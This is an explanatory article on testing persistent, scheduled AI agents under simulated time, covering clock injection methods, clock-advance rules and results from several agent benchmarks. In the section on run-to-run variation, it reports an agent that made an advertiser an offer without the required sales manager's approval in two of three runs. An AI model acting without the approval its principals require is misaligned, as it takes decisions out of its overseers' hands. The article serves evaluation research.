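# Testing always-on AI agents with simulated time

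## What is an always-on agent, and why not simply run it and wait?

An always-on agent is an AI agent that persists across sessions and acts on schedules and events as well as on direct requests. A plain chatbot works only when somebody types a question, whereas an always-on agent may serve the same person or team for months, checking a calendar each morning, handling mail as it arrives, and using in March what it stored in January. Its developers want to know how it will behave over those months, but they change it too often to wait that long to test each version. Instead, they control its clock and feed it a prepared series of messages and alerts, so they can simulate weeks of activity in a few hours.

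Several such products appeared in 2026. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of Anthropic's Claude that joins a team's Slack channels, remembers relevant information from them and plans tasks for later. In October, Anthropic opened a waitlist for a "proactive agent" app (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT with their own cloud computers (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). Mithun MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* lists OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark among the agents that read email and shop for their users.

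### The parts of the agent

An always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, with no model running, and wakes now and then for a stretch of work called a run, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026). The run takes place inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. The agent's continuity comes from information that outlasts the session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on that information. An agent that wakes once a day counts as always-on if stored records shape what it does on waking. A program that runs around the clock but wipes its records after every request does not count. This definition would also include a chatbot that has a good memory but only ever answers questions. Only agents that also act unprompted need a simulated clock.

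*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent as a pair, *A* = (*H*, *M*). *M* is the language model, and *H* is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and memory, and decides when it runs. The model on its own retains nothing from one day to the next, so the harness has to supply any earlier information it needs from memory, which may be a folder of notes or a database. Ding and colleagues would also count open commitments, permissions and stored passwords as part of this lasting state.

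A trigger mechanism wakes the agent. With a sleep timer, the model sets a duration and the harness resumes when the time is up. A scheduled job (a "cron job") runs at set times. A watcher is a small program, often written by the model, that uses little compute to check a condition and calls the model only when the condition holds. The last part, the event stream, is outside the agent and consists of the timed messages, alerts and changes that reach the agent or its surroundings.

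### One ordinary day

Cloudflare hosts such software, and its documentation *Long-running agents* builds up an example agent that manages a team's project. The agent's day might go like this.

At nine in the morning, a scheduled job starts. The platform loads the agent's stored state, the harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions and the task list, and the model checks for overdue work and sends reminders. After about two minutes with nothing to do, the agent hibernates. It keeps whatever it wrote to its database but loses running timers and any variables held only in working memory.

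At noon a team member answers a status email, and her reply wakes the agent. Suppose she writes that the design review has moved to Thursday and asks the agent not to tell the client yet. The agent changes the date, stores both facts and goes back to sleep. The afternoon is quiet, and the agent should do nothing. At midnight a housekeeping job archives old tasks. Many agents also consolidate their memory at night, when a program merges the day's notes into fewer, more lasting ones. If the merged note keeps "review on Thursday" but loses "don't tell the client", nothing looks wrong until the next morning's run.

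A tester can put an agent through a day like this without waiting for it. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Apple that does this, and traces one simulated Monday in detail. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an added memory system named GBrain. At 10:00 the software prompted the agent to save the key facts of the previous day, and a new session opened. Ten rounds of work followed. The simulated clock then jumped 15.6 hours in one real second, to 02:00, when memory consolidation turned eight saved facts into three. Finally, the clock jumped eight hours to the next morning.

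That Monday was part of a scenario, which consists of a starting state, an event stream and a way of grading what the agent did. (A scenario battery is a set of scenarios that represents the conditions an agent will meet in use.) The scenario covered 40 calendar days on the simulated clock, which the tester controls and the agent reads as the present. It took 11.0 hours of wall-clock time, or real-world time. The compression ratio is simulated time divided by wall-clock time, in this case 960 hours over 11, or about 87.

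### What a single session leaves out

Most well-known agent tests need no such machinery. SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, gives the agent a code repository and a reported problem, and the agent passes if its fix works. Nothing in the repository changes while the agent thinks, and nothing carries over to the next task. This is a reasonable way to measure programming, but we learn very little from it about the agent in the example day.

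An always-on agent has to act at the right time. ReLiveGym consists of eight tasks in which an agent follows weeks of replayed news, prices and social-media posts. In one task, the agent must raise an alert before a prediction market moves, and a correct alert after the move earns nothing. Another penalizes the agent for declaring a controversy settled too early. Jin and colleagues found that on two tasks involving routine work in a web browser, agents that set their own sleep timers sometimes skipped entire days, while the same models could do far better with scheduled jobs. The models were evidently able to do the work but were asleep when it was due, a failure that can't occur in a test that lasts one sitting.

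It is just as hard to see whether an agent holds back when a test begins with an instruction, because the instruction already establishes that something needs doing. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) therefore adds simulated users who act in the environment, so the assistant must work out whether to offer help. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes cases in which the agent should do nothing because the opportunity has passed or somebody has already dealt with the matter. The best figures on restraint come from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which places an agent in a simulated organization for one workday, with language models playing its colleagues. Of the 566 graded checks, 28.6% concern something the agent must *not* do. Letting the models reason for longer cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%, so it would be unwise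 to infer restraint from a score for completing tasks.

A single-session benchmark cannot detect an action that is wrong only because of state the agent inherited from an earlier session, as Ding and colleagues point out. For example, a stored credential may still work long after the user meant it to lapse, or the agent may give an old summary more weight than fresh evidence. Memory also affects how well the agent performs. In the 40-day scenario, Jung and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code passed 48.8% of rounds with memory switched off, 65.0% with Claude Code's own memory, and 74.0% once they added GBrain. A benchmark that starts every task afresh would have given those three agents little chance to differ.

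### The case against waiting

One could test all this by deploying the agent and watching, but newer models may supersede the agent's model before a long trial ends. Suppose a team had started a six-month trial of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its release date, 23 April 2026. By the end of the trial, in late October, OpenAI had released two successors. On the workdays of Barres and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passes 20.3% of tasks on a single run, while the second successor, Astra 6, passes 50.0%. The team's results would have described an agent that nobody had much reason to use any more. Other makers release models at a similar pace. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Claude Opus 5 to 24 July, and Opus 5.5 followed 60 days later.

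A real week also happens only once. If version A runs this week and version B does better next week, the cause may be the version, the week or luck. Luck can matter a lot. Barres and colleagues ran their best agent, Astra 6.2, through the same day at a television station three times. The agent had to deal with a displaced show without offering the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agreed. It passed every check in one run and made the offer without approval in the other two. Across all tasks, it succeeded at least once in three tries on 84.0% and all three times on 50.0%. The second figure is pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all *k* independent runs, with *k* = 3. On every ReLiveGym task, too, the largest part of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same trigger mechanism. A tester has to be able to replay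 the week to separate such noise from a real improvement.

Comparing agents also quickly multiplies the number of runs. Jung and colleagues ran each of ten models with ten combinations of harness and memory through the 40 days, for a total of 4,000 agent-days. In real time, doing these runs one after another would take about eleven years. Doing them all at once would take 40 days but would require a hundred identical offices.

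Testing an agent in a real company can also cause harm. On one of the failed days at the television station, the advertiser believed the slot was available, and the agent's later correction could not unsend the offer. No one lost anything, because the advertiser was a language model. To learn how an agent handles a fraudulent invoice or a permission granted by mistake, a tester has to create the situation, and there are few real companies where it would be ethical to do that.

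### The case for waiting

Someone has to write or record every event in a simulated day, or build the program that generates it. Running the simulation faster doesn't change this. Only field evaluation, which measures an agent during real use with real people, systems and time, includes events the tester failed to imagine.

CoworkerBench is a good illustration because it was built carefully. The researchers kept 100 of 3,354 tasks, each after two researchers had voted for it. Outside reviewers then read the tasks, and an auditing agent searched them for defects. A quality-control team upheld 209 of the agent's 367 findings, and the researchers fixed those. Then 54 professionals did some of the workdays themselves. In one task, a financial controller turned out to order, and then approve, an act that the grading forbids. The professionals mostly found the days realistic, but found the simulated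 colleagues terser and more formal than real ones.

To keep runs comparable, Barres and colleagues deliberately exclude live meetings, conversations between colleagues that don't involve the agent, and anything that happens while the agent is working. Real workplaces have all three, along with unreliable infrastructure. Anthropic warns developers that two events arriving together can start competing runs, and that a crash can lose an event. Cloudflare warns that a software update may stop an agent halfway through a task. A simulated day includes such problems only if the tester thinks to add them, whereas in a real deployment they occur without being planned, and in combination.

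People are even harder to simulate. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* notes that repeated interruptions may annoy a user and make later help less welcome. A simulator can model this, but the simulated user loses patience in the way its designer expected. Finding out whether a real manager quietly mutes the agent in the fifth week requires studying real managers.

The objections to waiting are also weaker than they seem. Much of what developers learn from a long deployment is about the event queue, the permissions and the habits of the people around the agent, and it stays useful after the model is replaced. Developers can limit the harm with narrow permissions and a small first group of users. They could reasonably use simulated days to choose between versions under known conditions, and real deployments to find conditions missing from the scenarios, though a failure that happens once in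 several months is hard to catch either way.

### A clock, a queue and a rule

The jumps rely on discrete-event simulation, which engineers used to model factories and bank queues long before language models existed. It needs a clock, a queue of scheduled events, and a rule for advancing the clock.

In the project manager's day, the clock might start at 08:55, with the deadline check at 09:00, the team member's email at 12:00 and the housekeeping at midnight in the queue. Under a rule called next-event advance, whenever nothing is happening, the simulator moves the clock straight to the earliest event in the queue and runs it. The clock therefore moves to 09:00, when the agent wakes and sends its reminders. One reminder prompts a simulated colleague to answer 40 minutes later, which adds an event at 09:40, ahead of the noon email, so the agent's own actions help shape the rest of its day.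 Once the agent has dealt with the email, the queue holds nothing before midnight, and the clock skips the afternoon without any waiting.

A bank simulation can draw the length of each customer's visit from a table, but an agent takes real time to think and run its tools. Testers disagree about how far to advance the simulated clock while the agent works. Barres and colleagues advance it 30 seconds per model turn, Jung and colleagues keep it in step with real time, and Jin and colleagues don't advance it.

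The agent's software must also use simulated time. If the simulation has reached midnight but the computer's own clock still shows two in the afternoon, the housekeeping job does not run and the agent's notes carry the wrong time. The tester therefore replaces the real time with simulated time, called injected time, everywhere the agent or its software could read the time.

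## How does a tester control what time the agent thinks it is?

A language model has no clock and learns the date from text. An always-on agent sees dates in its system prompt (the standing instructions that open a session), file listings, stored memories, and the output of the shell (the command line it uses to run programs). Agents use these dates. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate their own running time, found time cues in the log of every run, including file dates, dates in a project's change history, and test durations in seconds. Many of the agents spent their sessions searching their own transcripts for clock readings. A tester who changes the date in one place but not another therefore gives the agent conflicting dates.

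Testers can inject time in several ways. The simplest is to add a line of text stating the time, and the most thorough is to change what a program receives when it requests the time from the operating system.

### Writing the date into the prompt

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the date in the messages to the agent. Its benchmark covers 44 simulated workdays and tests whether agents can learn from their mistakes. One sample message starts with "Sat 2026-02-21 07:25 EST" and asks the agent to add ten Friday meetings to a calendar. This method takes no extra effort and works with any agent, and it is good enough when the conversation contains everything the task needs.

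The rest of the computer, however, stays on real time. If the agent runs the shell command `date`, it gets the real date of the test, and any file it saves has that date in its timestamp. Some harnesses, including Claude Code, also insert a date at the start of a session, so a dated message could contradict the text just above it. Four of the five house rules in the benchmark require the agent to write a date or time, for instance at the start of each file name, so the agent has to choose which source to use. A grading program that checks only the date's format would not detect a wrong choice.

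### Offering a tool that reports the time

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives the agent a `get_current_time` tool. The tool reads a simulated clock, which also determines when emails and messages reach the agent's apps. The apps store their data inside the simulation, so their records can also have simulated timestamps. Barres and colleagues likewise keep the clock in a program that sits between the agent and its apps, so deadlines apply equally to slow and fast models.

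This is enough if the agent can use only the simulated apps. An agent that also has an ordinary shell can still run `date` and get the real time. The agent also has to call the tool, and it may not if it assumes it already knows the date.

### Passing a clock into the code

Neither a dated prompt nor a time tool affects the harness's own timers. A tester who can change the source code can make it take the time from a clock object that the tester passes in. This object reads the computer's clock in deployment and the simulated clock in a test.

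*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) recommends that agents built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions get the current time, delays and timeouts from their environment. The agent's code must not read the system clock or call the system's sleep function. The environment also supplies random numbers, so that the tester can reproduce a run.

Every part of the program has to follow the rule, including third-party libraries. A tester who wants to run a commercial agent unmodified cannot impose the rule.

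### Keeping the clock in a database

An always-on agent may run as several processes that share a database, and these must all use the same date. Phoenix, in *Simulate Users Over Time to Find the Bugs Integration Tests Cannot See*, solved this problem for a web application that prepares children for a school entrance exam. Simulated pupils, parents and tutors use the application for weeks at a time. Like an agent harness, the application has a server, background workers, scheduled jobs and stored records, though it isn't an AI agent.

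The database holds a single number, the offset, and

simulated time = real time + offset.

To move to Tuesday at 09:00, the test program subtracts the current real time from Tuesday at 09:00 and stores the result as the new offset. All the processes read the same offset.

Getting the database, server and workers to read the offset takes more work. Phoenix's database, Postgres, gets the current time from a built-in function, `now()`, and Phoenix adds a function of the same name that includes the offset. Ordinary queries use the replacement, but columns that fill in the current time by default still use the original, because Postgres ties them to it when it creates the table. The test program therefore has to find and rewrite a few hundred of these defaults. A separate patch replaces the JavaScript date function in the server and workers, and checks the offset every 250 milliseconds. Any default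 the program misses puts the real date into a record without causing a crash, so nobody may notice the error until a later calculation goes wrong.

### Intercepting the operating system's time calls

*libfaketime* is a small library that can change the time a program receives without modifying its code. On Linux, most programs get the time by calling a function in a shared system library. A setting called `LD_PRELOAD` loads libfaketime ahead of that library, so the program calls libfaketime's versions of the time functions and receives the simulated time. In the documentation's example, the computer's date is 23 November, and running `date` with an offset of minus 15 days prints 8 November. Other programs on the same computer still get the real time.

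The interception also covers file dates. Debian's *faketime* command starts programs under libfaketime, and according to its manual, those programs see file dates relative to the simulated time. This works while the offset stays fixed, but a test that skips nights changes the offset with every skip. Suppose an agent saves a report at 17:00 on Monday and the clock then jumps 16 hours. If the library adds the current offset to the real date on the disk, the report now appears to date from 09:00 on Tuesday.

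The settings can also cause unexpected problems. With a fixed date, the clock stands still, and a mail program that checks for messages every few minutes may never check again. With a fixed starting time, each new process starts from that time by default. Every `date` command is a new process, so an agent that runs it throughout the day gets the same answer each time. If the tester changes the time through a configuration file, running programs may take up to ten seconds to pick up the change. The documentation has remedies for all three problems, but the tester has to know to look for them.

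The table gives the time that each part of an agent would see if the tester used one method alone.

| Method | System prompt | Shell | Scheduled jobs | Memory timestamps | File dates | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | Simulated where the tester writes it | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Time tool | Real if the harness adds a date | Real | Simulated if the environment runs them | Simulated inside its apps | Real outside its apps | Real unless simulated apps replace them |
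| Clock object | Simulated if the harness uses it | Real | Simulated if they use it | Simulated if the memory code uses it | Real | Real |
| Database clock | Simulated if the harness reads it | Real | Simulated if they read it | Simulated if stored there | Real | Real |
| libfaketime | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, if the memory system runs locally | Simulated, but may shift after a jump | Real |

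### Three unmodified agents on one clock

Jung and colleagues chose libfaketime for SCLATE because they wanted to run Claude Code, Codex and Hermes without changing their source code. Each agent and its memory system run together in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The tester starts the agent and memory system with libfaketime preloaded. Otherwise, connecting an agent to SCLATE requires only an adapter, some configuration files and a few environment variables, one of which holds the address for calls to the model.

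A scheduler outside the agent sets the simulated clock. The adapter looks up the jobs the agent has scheduled for itself so the scheduler can work out when they are due. For the MetaClaw scenario, Jung and colleagues removed the written dates from the prompts, so the agents had to get the date as they would in normal use.

The evidence that this worked consists mainly of log excerpts. On the 23rd workday, Claude Code's opening context gives the date as 15 April 2026, and Hermes's gives it as Wednesday, 15 April. These dates match the schedule, since the sixth workday was Monday, 23 March, and the 23rd workday falls 17 working days later. Other excerpts show the agents running shell commands that return simulated time, and the memory systems Mem0 and Hindsight storing it with their records. The harnesses' scheduled jobs and GBrain's nightly consolidation also ran at their simulated times.

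I find this fairly convincing for the parts it covers, because the date reached them by different routes. 

Excerpts can show that the right date appeared in certain places, but they cannot rule out a wrong date elsewhere. Jung and colleagues also limit their claim to programs that libfaketime can intercept. When they run *Gaia2* in the same system, the agent reaches its apps through command-line tools that run with another user's privileges. Because libfaketime has no effect on such tools, any that read the clock directly would get the real time.

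### What resists control

Some programs never make the call that libfaketime intercepts. Statically linked programs carry their own copy of the system functions, so libfaketime has nothing to replace when they load. Programs written in Go, and some versions of Java, often bypass the interception by loading system libraries themselves. Java also usually hangs if libfaketime changes the monotonic clock, a counter without a date that programs use to measure waiting times. The tester can exempt this clock, but then the program has simulated dates and real timers, so a jump of eight hours does not shorten the wait on an eight-hour timer.

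A simulated date can stop a web browser from opening secure websites. Each site identifies itself with a certificate that is valid between two dates, and the browser checks those dates against its own clock. If the simulated date falls outside that period, the browser refuses the connection or shows a warning. The harness can have the same problem when it contacts the model's provider. Jung and colleagues send model calls through a local proxy, which they built to record the calls for training. A proxy like this could also avoid the certificate problem if it ran on real time.

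Browsers also use time to pace animations and run the timers inside a page, so a menu may never finish opening if the clock is frozen. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running its tests in real time. The agents watch ten imitation web applications for events such as a new job posting, and a speed factor spreads the events of a ten-minute task over 40 minutes or more. The speed factor does not change the 30 extra seconds agents get at the end, which are 5% of a ten-minute task but only 1.25% of a 40-minute one.

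If the tester leaves the browser on real time while the server runs on simulated time, relative timestamps are wrong. Phoenix sent AI agents through the exam application in a browser to look for faults. Two of the ten faults they reported came from mismatched clocks, not from the application. The browser had worked out phrases like "3 days ago" from the real time, while the server's clock was hours ahead.

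A login token, which keeps a user or program signed in for a limited period, expires according to the clock of the system that checks it. In Phoenix's system, tokens expire in simulated time, so the simulated adults sign in again each morning. An outside server checks its tokens against its own clock. If the whole test takes less than a real day, a one-day token never expires during it, and the tester doesn't find out that the agent would lose access on its second day of real use. An agent that compares the token with its simulated clock may also discard a login that the server would still accept.

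Testers can't reset an outside server's clock, so they usually replace the server. Jin and colleagues replay recorded weeks in an environment that returns only what was visible in the recording by the current simulated time. Live web search has no such limit, so an agent in a scenario set in April could read about events from October.

### A Tuesday that is also a Friday

Suppose a tester runs a scenario on Friday, 17 April 2026. The messages to the agent are dated Tuesday, 14 April, but everything else on the computer uses real time. The user asks the agent to save a status report under a file name that starts with today's date, and to apologize to the client if Thursday's deadline has passed.

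To check the date, the agent runs `date` and gets Friday. It then lists the project folder, where the files that the tester copied in that morning also carry Friday's date. With two sources against one, the agent saves the report as `20260417_status.md` and sends the client an apology. The grader checks for a filename starting with `20260414` and no email, so the agent fails both checks. The log makes the agent look careless, as if it had bothered the client for no reason, but the same steps would have been right in a real office.

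The error can spread into the following days. The memory system stamps its note of Tuesday's work with 17 April. When the user asks on simulated Wednesday what the agent did yesterday, the agent searches for notes from 14 April and finds none, so the tester also records a memory failure. An agent that copied the date from the message would have passed the first two checks, so the split clock can cause a less careful agent to score higher than a more careful one.

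### Checking that the clock is consistent

A tester can catch most of these faults with a few cheap checks:

- Before the first run and after a jump, read the date from the system prompt, the shell, a new file, a new memory record and the database, and compare each with the simulated clock.
- Repeat the reading from every kind of program the agent can start, including the browser and any compiled tools.
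- Save a file, jump to the next day, and make sure the file still carries the earlier date.
- Schedule a trivial job for 02:00 and confirm that it runs once, at 02:00 simulated time.
- Create a login that lasts an hour, jump two hours, and see whether it still works.
- Search the stored timestamps for dates outside the scenario. Phoenix does this at the end of each simulated day for eleven timestamp columns and has never found a leak. The search works only if the real date lies outside the simulated period, so it would miss the Friday in the example if the scenario ran for the whole of April. Setting the scenario months away makes leaks easy to spot, at the price of more trouble with certificates.

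## When should the simulated clock move?

Once every part of the agent reads the same clock, the tester has to decide when that clock moves. Next-event advance skips the time when nothing is happening. But a language model may take a few seconds or several minutes to produce its next step, and in a real office mail keeps arriving during that time. The tester must also choose how much simulated time passes while the model works, and that choice can determine whether the agent passes or fails.

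Most of the rules in use fit one formula. If a turn is one response from the model together with the tool calls in it, then

simulated time after a turn = time before the turn + price of the turn + any wait the agent asked for.

The tester decides how much simulated time passes while the model thinks. This can be zero, a fixed amount, or the number of seconds the model actually took.

For example, a client might ask at 14:00:00 on the simulated clock whether Thursday's delivery is still on, with a reply due within 180 simulated seconds. The agent needs five turns to read the message, find the order, check the calendar, look at the contract and send its answer. Each turn takes 50 real seconds, so the answer is ready after 250 real seconds.

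### Thinking for free

The simplest rule is to pause the simulated world while the agent works. SWE-bench and τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, both do this. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so waiting has no effect. The agent in the example answers the client at 14:00:00, and an agent that took an hour over each turn would be recorded as answering at the same time. Barres and colleagues compared how 17 benchmarks, including their own, handle time. Eight don't represent time, and three only count turns.

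*ARE* (2025), a Meta Superintelligence Labs paper about the platform behind *Gaia2*, argues that a paused world can't test whether an agent adapts to news that arrives mid-task or handles a user who writes while it is busy.

In Jin and colleagues' setup, thinking still takes no simulated time, but waiting does. The clock stands still while the model reads the news or works through a web page. It moves only when the agent sleeps, when a watcher program waits, or when a run ends and another job is scheduled for later. The client again gets an answer at 14:00:00, unless the agent sleeps for five minutes first.

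They chose this rule because their agents act only occasionally over several weeks. Four weeks contain about 2.4 million seconds, so the 250 seconds in the example would be about 0.01% of the run. An agent also can't think without limit, because each run has a fixed budget for model calls and ends when that budget is spent.

The simplification is riskier in their news task, where an alert earns credit only if it comes before a prediction market moves. The replayed prices change minute by minute. If a model takes four minutes to judge an article and the price jumps after two, the simulator records the alert as coming before the jump, though a real user would have received it two minutes after. How much this inflates the scores depends on how often prices move within minutes of the news.

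### Real time, with or without a speed factor

At the other extreme, the simulated clock can run at the same speed as the real one. The client then gets the answer at 14:04:10, which is 70 seconds late. This approach doesn't require detecting whether the agent is busy, and it doesn't disrupt browsers or internal timers, but simulating a day takes a day of real time.

A speed factor reduces the real time needed to simulate a day, but it multiplies the simulated time the agent spends thinking by the same amount. Barres and colleagues ran the clock at eight times real speed when professionals took the agent's place, so that a working day lasted an hour at most. At that speed, the five turns in the example take 2,000 simulated seconds, and the client hears back at 14:33:20. The agent would meet the deadline only at a factor of 0.72 or less, with simulated time passing more slowly than real time.

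For the professionals, the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time, so a minute spent writing an email used up eight minutes of the working day. Each model turn took 30 simulated seconds, whatever its length. The professionals and the models therefore worked under different time pressure, even though they had the same inboxes and deadlines. Barres and colleagues list the faster clock among the conditions to bear in mind when comparing the two.

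### Charging the time the model really took

*ARE* describes a way to charge for real thinking time without sitting through the idle time. Each event in its queue has either a fixed time or a delay after some other event, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent's message. While the agent works, the platform repeats a loop:

1. Move the clock on with real time.
2. Take any event that is now due, provided that everything it depends on has already happened, and apply it to the simulated apps.
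3. Log the event and, if the scenario's settings call for it, create a notification.
4. Before the next call to the model, add any new notifications to the agent's context.

If an email arrives ten seconds into a 50-second response, the inbox changes at once, but the agent doesn't see the email until the response ends 40 seconds later.

The agent also has one tool that pauses for a set duration and another that pauses until the next notification. When the agent calls either one, the platform stops following real time and switches to next-event advance, so an empty hour takes almost no real time to simulate.

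Suppose the agent has asked a colleague to say who will order the cab, and must order one itself if it gets no answer within three minutes. The colleague's answer is scheduled to arrive after 70 seconds. If the agent waits for the next notification, the clock moves to 70 seconds and the agent reads the answer. If it waits the full three minutes, the answer still arrives at 70 seconds, but the agent doesn't see it until 180. Either way, the real wait is very short. The clock also stops after the agent reports back to the user, until the next instruction or event.

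Model providers sometimes have outages or refuse requests because of rate limits, and a tester would not want these delays to count against an agent. *Gaia2* therefore pauses the clock during each response, then advances it by the time the response took to generate. The agent in the example still answers at 14:04:10 and misses the deadline, as it would in real time. It would have met the deadline if its turns had taken 36 seconds or less.

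### How much the price of thinking matters

*Gaia2* provides the best evidence on the size of the effect. Its Time scenarios are 160 tasks of up to five minutes in which the agent has to act at the right moment, for example by buying shoes as soon as they are in stock. The researchers ran these tasks with the simulated clock advancing by the model's measured latency (the time it takes to respond), and again in an "instant" mode, in which responses took no simulated time.

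Changing the clock from the default mode to instant mode reversed the ranking of two models from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

The grading makes the score of exactly zero plausible, even for a model that passed 69.2% of the benchmark's ordinary multi-step tasks. *Gaia2* accepts a timed action from five seconds before it is due until 25 seconds after. When a task requires an action "immediately", it is due two seconds after the triggering event, so the agent has 27 seconds. An agent whose turns take 50 seconds will fail every such task, even if it chooses the right action. It has a better chance when the task gives a time in advance, because it can start early if it accounts for how long its turns take.

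When the model's latency counted toward simulated time, GPT-5 passed fewer of the Time tasks as it reasoned more, with 5.2% at its minimal reasoning setting, 2.3% at low and 0.0% at high. On the ordinary multi-step tasks, its score rose with more reasoning, from 31.9% at minimal to 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high.

Slowness explains only part of the failures, since GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the Time tasks when its thinking took no simulated time. The researchers also let models make several tool calls at once. GPT-5 at its low setting then finished Time tasks 207 seconds sooner on average, but its pass rate fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. They conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the models, not from their simple harness. Saving time overall may also not help much if the one response that matters still takes longer than 27 seconds.

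Later models do better. In 2026, Jung and colleagues ran five of them on the same 160 tasks, each in Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, with latency counted on the simulated clock. Scores ranged from 9.4% to 34.4%. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 2025 figures, because the harnesses differ and the grading is more lenient: Jung and colleagues judged each run as a whole after it ended, whereas *Gaia2* ends a run at the first failure. Agents can now meet some of these deadlines even when their thinking time counts, but because every run counted latency, the results don't show how many of the remaining failures come from slowness.

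### Thirty simulated seconds per turn

Barres and colleagues avoid the dependence on speed by advancing the clock 30 simulated seconds for each agent turn, regardless of which model takes the turn or how many tool calls it contains. The simulated colleagues' turns don't move the clock. Under this rule, the agent in the example uses 150 seconds and answers at 14:02:30, with 30 seconds to spare.

A run can have at most 200 turns, so thinking can take at most 100 simulated minutes of a day that typically lasts eight hours. Most of the day passes because the agent chooses to wait, usually with a tool that returns when something reaches the agent. The agent usually misses deadlines because it does things in the wrong order or misjudges when to wait.

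Agents sometimes misjudge how long to wait. Simulated colleagues typically take 12 minutes to notice a message, but in 154 of the failed checks the agent asked the right person a question, then went ahead within minutes without waiting for the answer. This mistake would be hard to observe in a simulated world with no clock, because waits would have no length.

More reasoning improves an agent's timing when the simulated clock advances by a fixed amount, however long the agent thinks. Barres and colleagues group together failures in which the agent was absent when needed, because it had signed off early or waited past a deadline. Across nine models, these fell from 4.5 per 100 graded checks at a lower reasoning setting to 2.2 at a higher one. In *Gaia2*, extra reasoning worsened GPT-5's timing. The tasks are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference in clocks would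 push the results in these directions. With a fixed advance, longer reasoning uses no extra simulated time, so it can't make the agent late.

Advancing the clock by a fixed amount for each action also makes the day easier to reproduce. The clock depends only on the agent's actions, so if two runs contain the same ones, the same scripted events happen at the same times. When a colleague has to act, the simulator stops the clock and lets the colleague finish before answering the agent, so the agent never sees a half-written message or competes with somebody for the same file.

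Because of this order, the clock cannot simulate a process that runs alongside the agent, as Barres and colleagues acknowledge. Everything happens either during the time the agent's actions take or at a single instant. The clock also cannot simulate the live meetings and the conversations between colleagues that CoworkerBench leaves out. If one colleague writes to another, the recipient reads the message only when the agent or the script next gives them a turn.

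Events can still happen during an agent's turn. If an email is due 20 seconds into a 30-second turn, it arrives at that moment with the right timestamp, though the agent can't see it until the turn ends. Similarly, a scripted change to a file can happen after the agent reads the file but before it replies.

### Flowing during work and jumping when idle

An unmodified commercial agent doesn't call a special waiting tool when it has nothing to do. It finishes its turn and sits there. Jung and colleagues therefore have the simulator work out whether the agent is busy. If it is, the clock flows at the speed of real time. If nothing is busy, the clock jumps to the next event. Simplified, the loop is:

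```
now = start of the scenario
repeat:
    ask every event source for its next event
    if the agent or a background job is busy:
        now = now + real time since the last pass     # flow
        if an event is due, run the earliest one
    else if there are no events left:
        stop
    else:
        next = the earliest event
        now = the later of now and next's time        # jump
        run next
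    read what the agent has done since the last pass
```

The simulator checks for events again on every pass because the agent's actions can add new ones, including jobs it schedules for itself. If two events are due at the same moment, the simulator orders them by source name so that the order is the same in every run. If an event fell due while the agent was working and has not run yet, the simulator uses the later of the current time and the event's due time, so the clock never goes backwards.

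The difficult part is knowing when the agent is busy. If the simulator jumped ahead while a tool was still running, hours would pass in the middle of the work. A program with a ten-minute limit might appear to have been running since the previous evening, and the harness might shut it down. The adapter that connects each agent to the simulator therefore reports whether a turn is still in progress. Background jobs, such as memory consolidation, can also keep the clock at real speed until they finish.

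In the example, the clock runs throughout the five turns, so the client gets the answer at 14:04:10. If nothing else is due before 16:00, the clock then jumps to that time.

In one of Jung and colleagues' traces, the clock alternated between flowing and jumping. The agent invited four people to a film night and told the user which day it had chosen. The scenario scheduled the four replies for 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds after the agent's message to the user. The agent soon finished its turn, and the clock jumped 102 seconds to the first reply. It flowed while the agent booked a cab for the first guest, jumped 15 seconds to the second reply, flowed again, and jumped 18 seconds to the third. The fourth reply came 11 seconds later, and the agent added the film night to the calendar 12.9 seconds after that, within the permitted window. The scenario covered 334 simulated seconds and took 201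 real seconds to run. The saving was small because the agent was working most of the time, but it is much larger over a quiet night.

Because the clock keeps moving while the agent works, events can also interrupt it. In another trace, an agent had started responding to one cancelled appointment when two more cancellations and a cab's arrival followed within 1.2 seconds. Claude Code held the three notifications until its first tool call returned, about seven seconds later, and then dealt with everything together. Across all the *Gaia2* runs with Claude Code, 36.0% of notifications reached the agent while it was working. A tester who freezes the world during each turn can't see how a harness handles these interruptions.

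### Real latency or a fixed price?

The argument for moving the simulated clock by the agent's real latency is that users experience that latency. If an agent takes four minutes to answer a question that needed an answer in three, it has failed the user, however good the answer is. Developers also partly control latency, since they decide how much reasoning to allow. If the clock stops while the agent thinks, or moves by a fixed amount, a developer comparing settings will tend to pick the slowest one and may learn about the delay only from customers.

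The argument against this is that the score then depends on how fast the servers respond. The agent in the example passes if its turns take 35 seconds and fails if they take 37, and heavy load at the provider could add those two seconds. Barres and colleagues make this objection to *Gaia2*, whose clock measures latency at the tester's end of the connection. The flow-and-jump clock has the same problem, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that it affects their own scores. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 passed 29.4% of the Time tasks in Hermes but only 13.8% in Codex. Codex may handle timed events badly with this model, or the responses may have been slower, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

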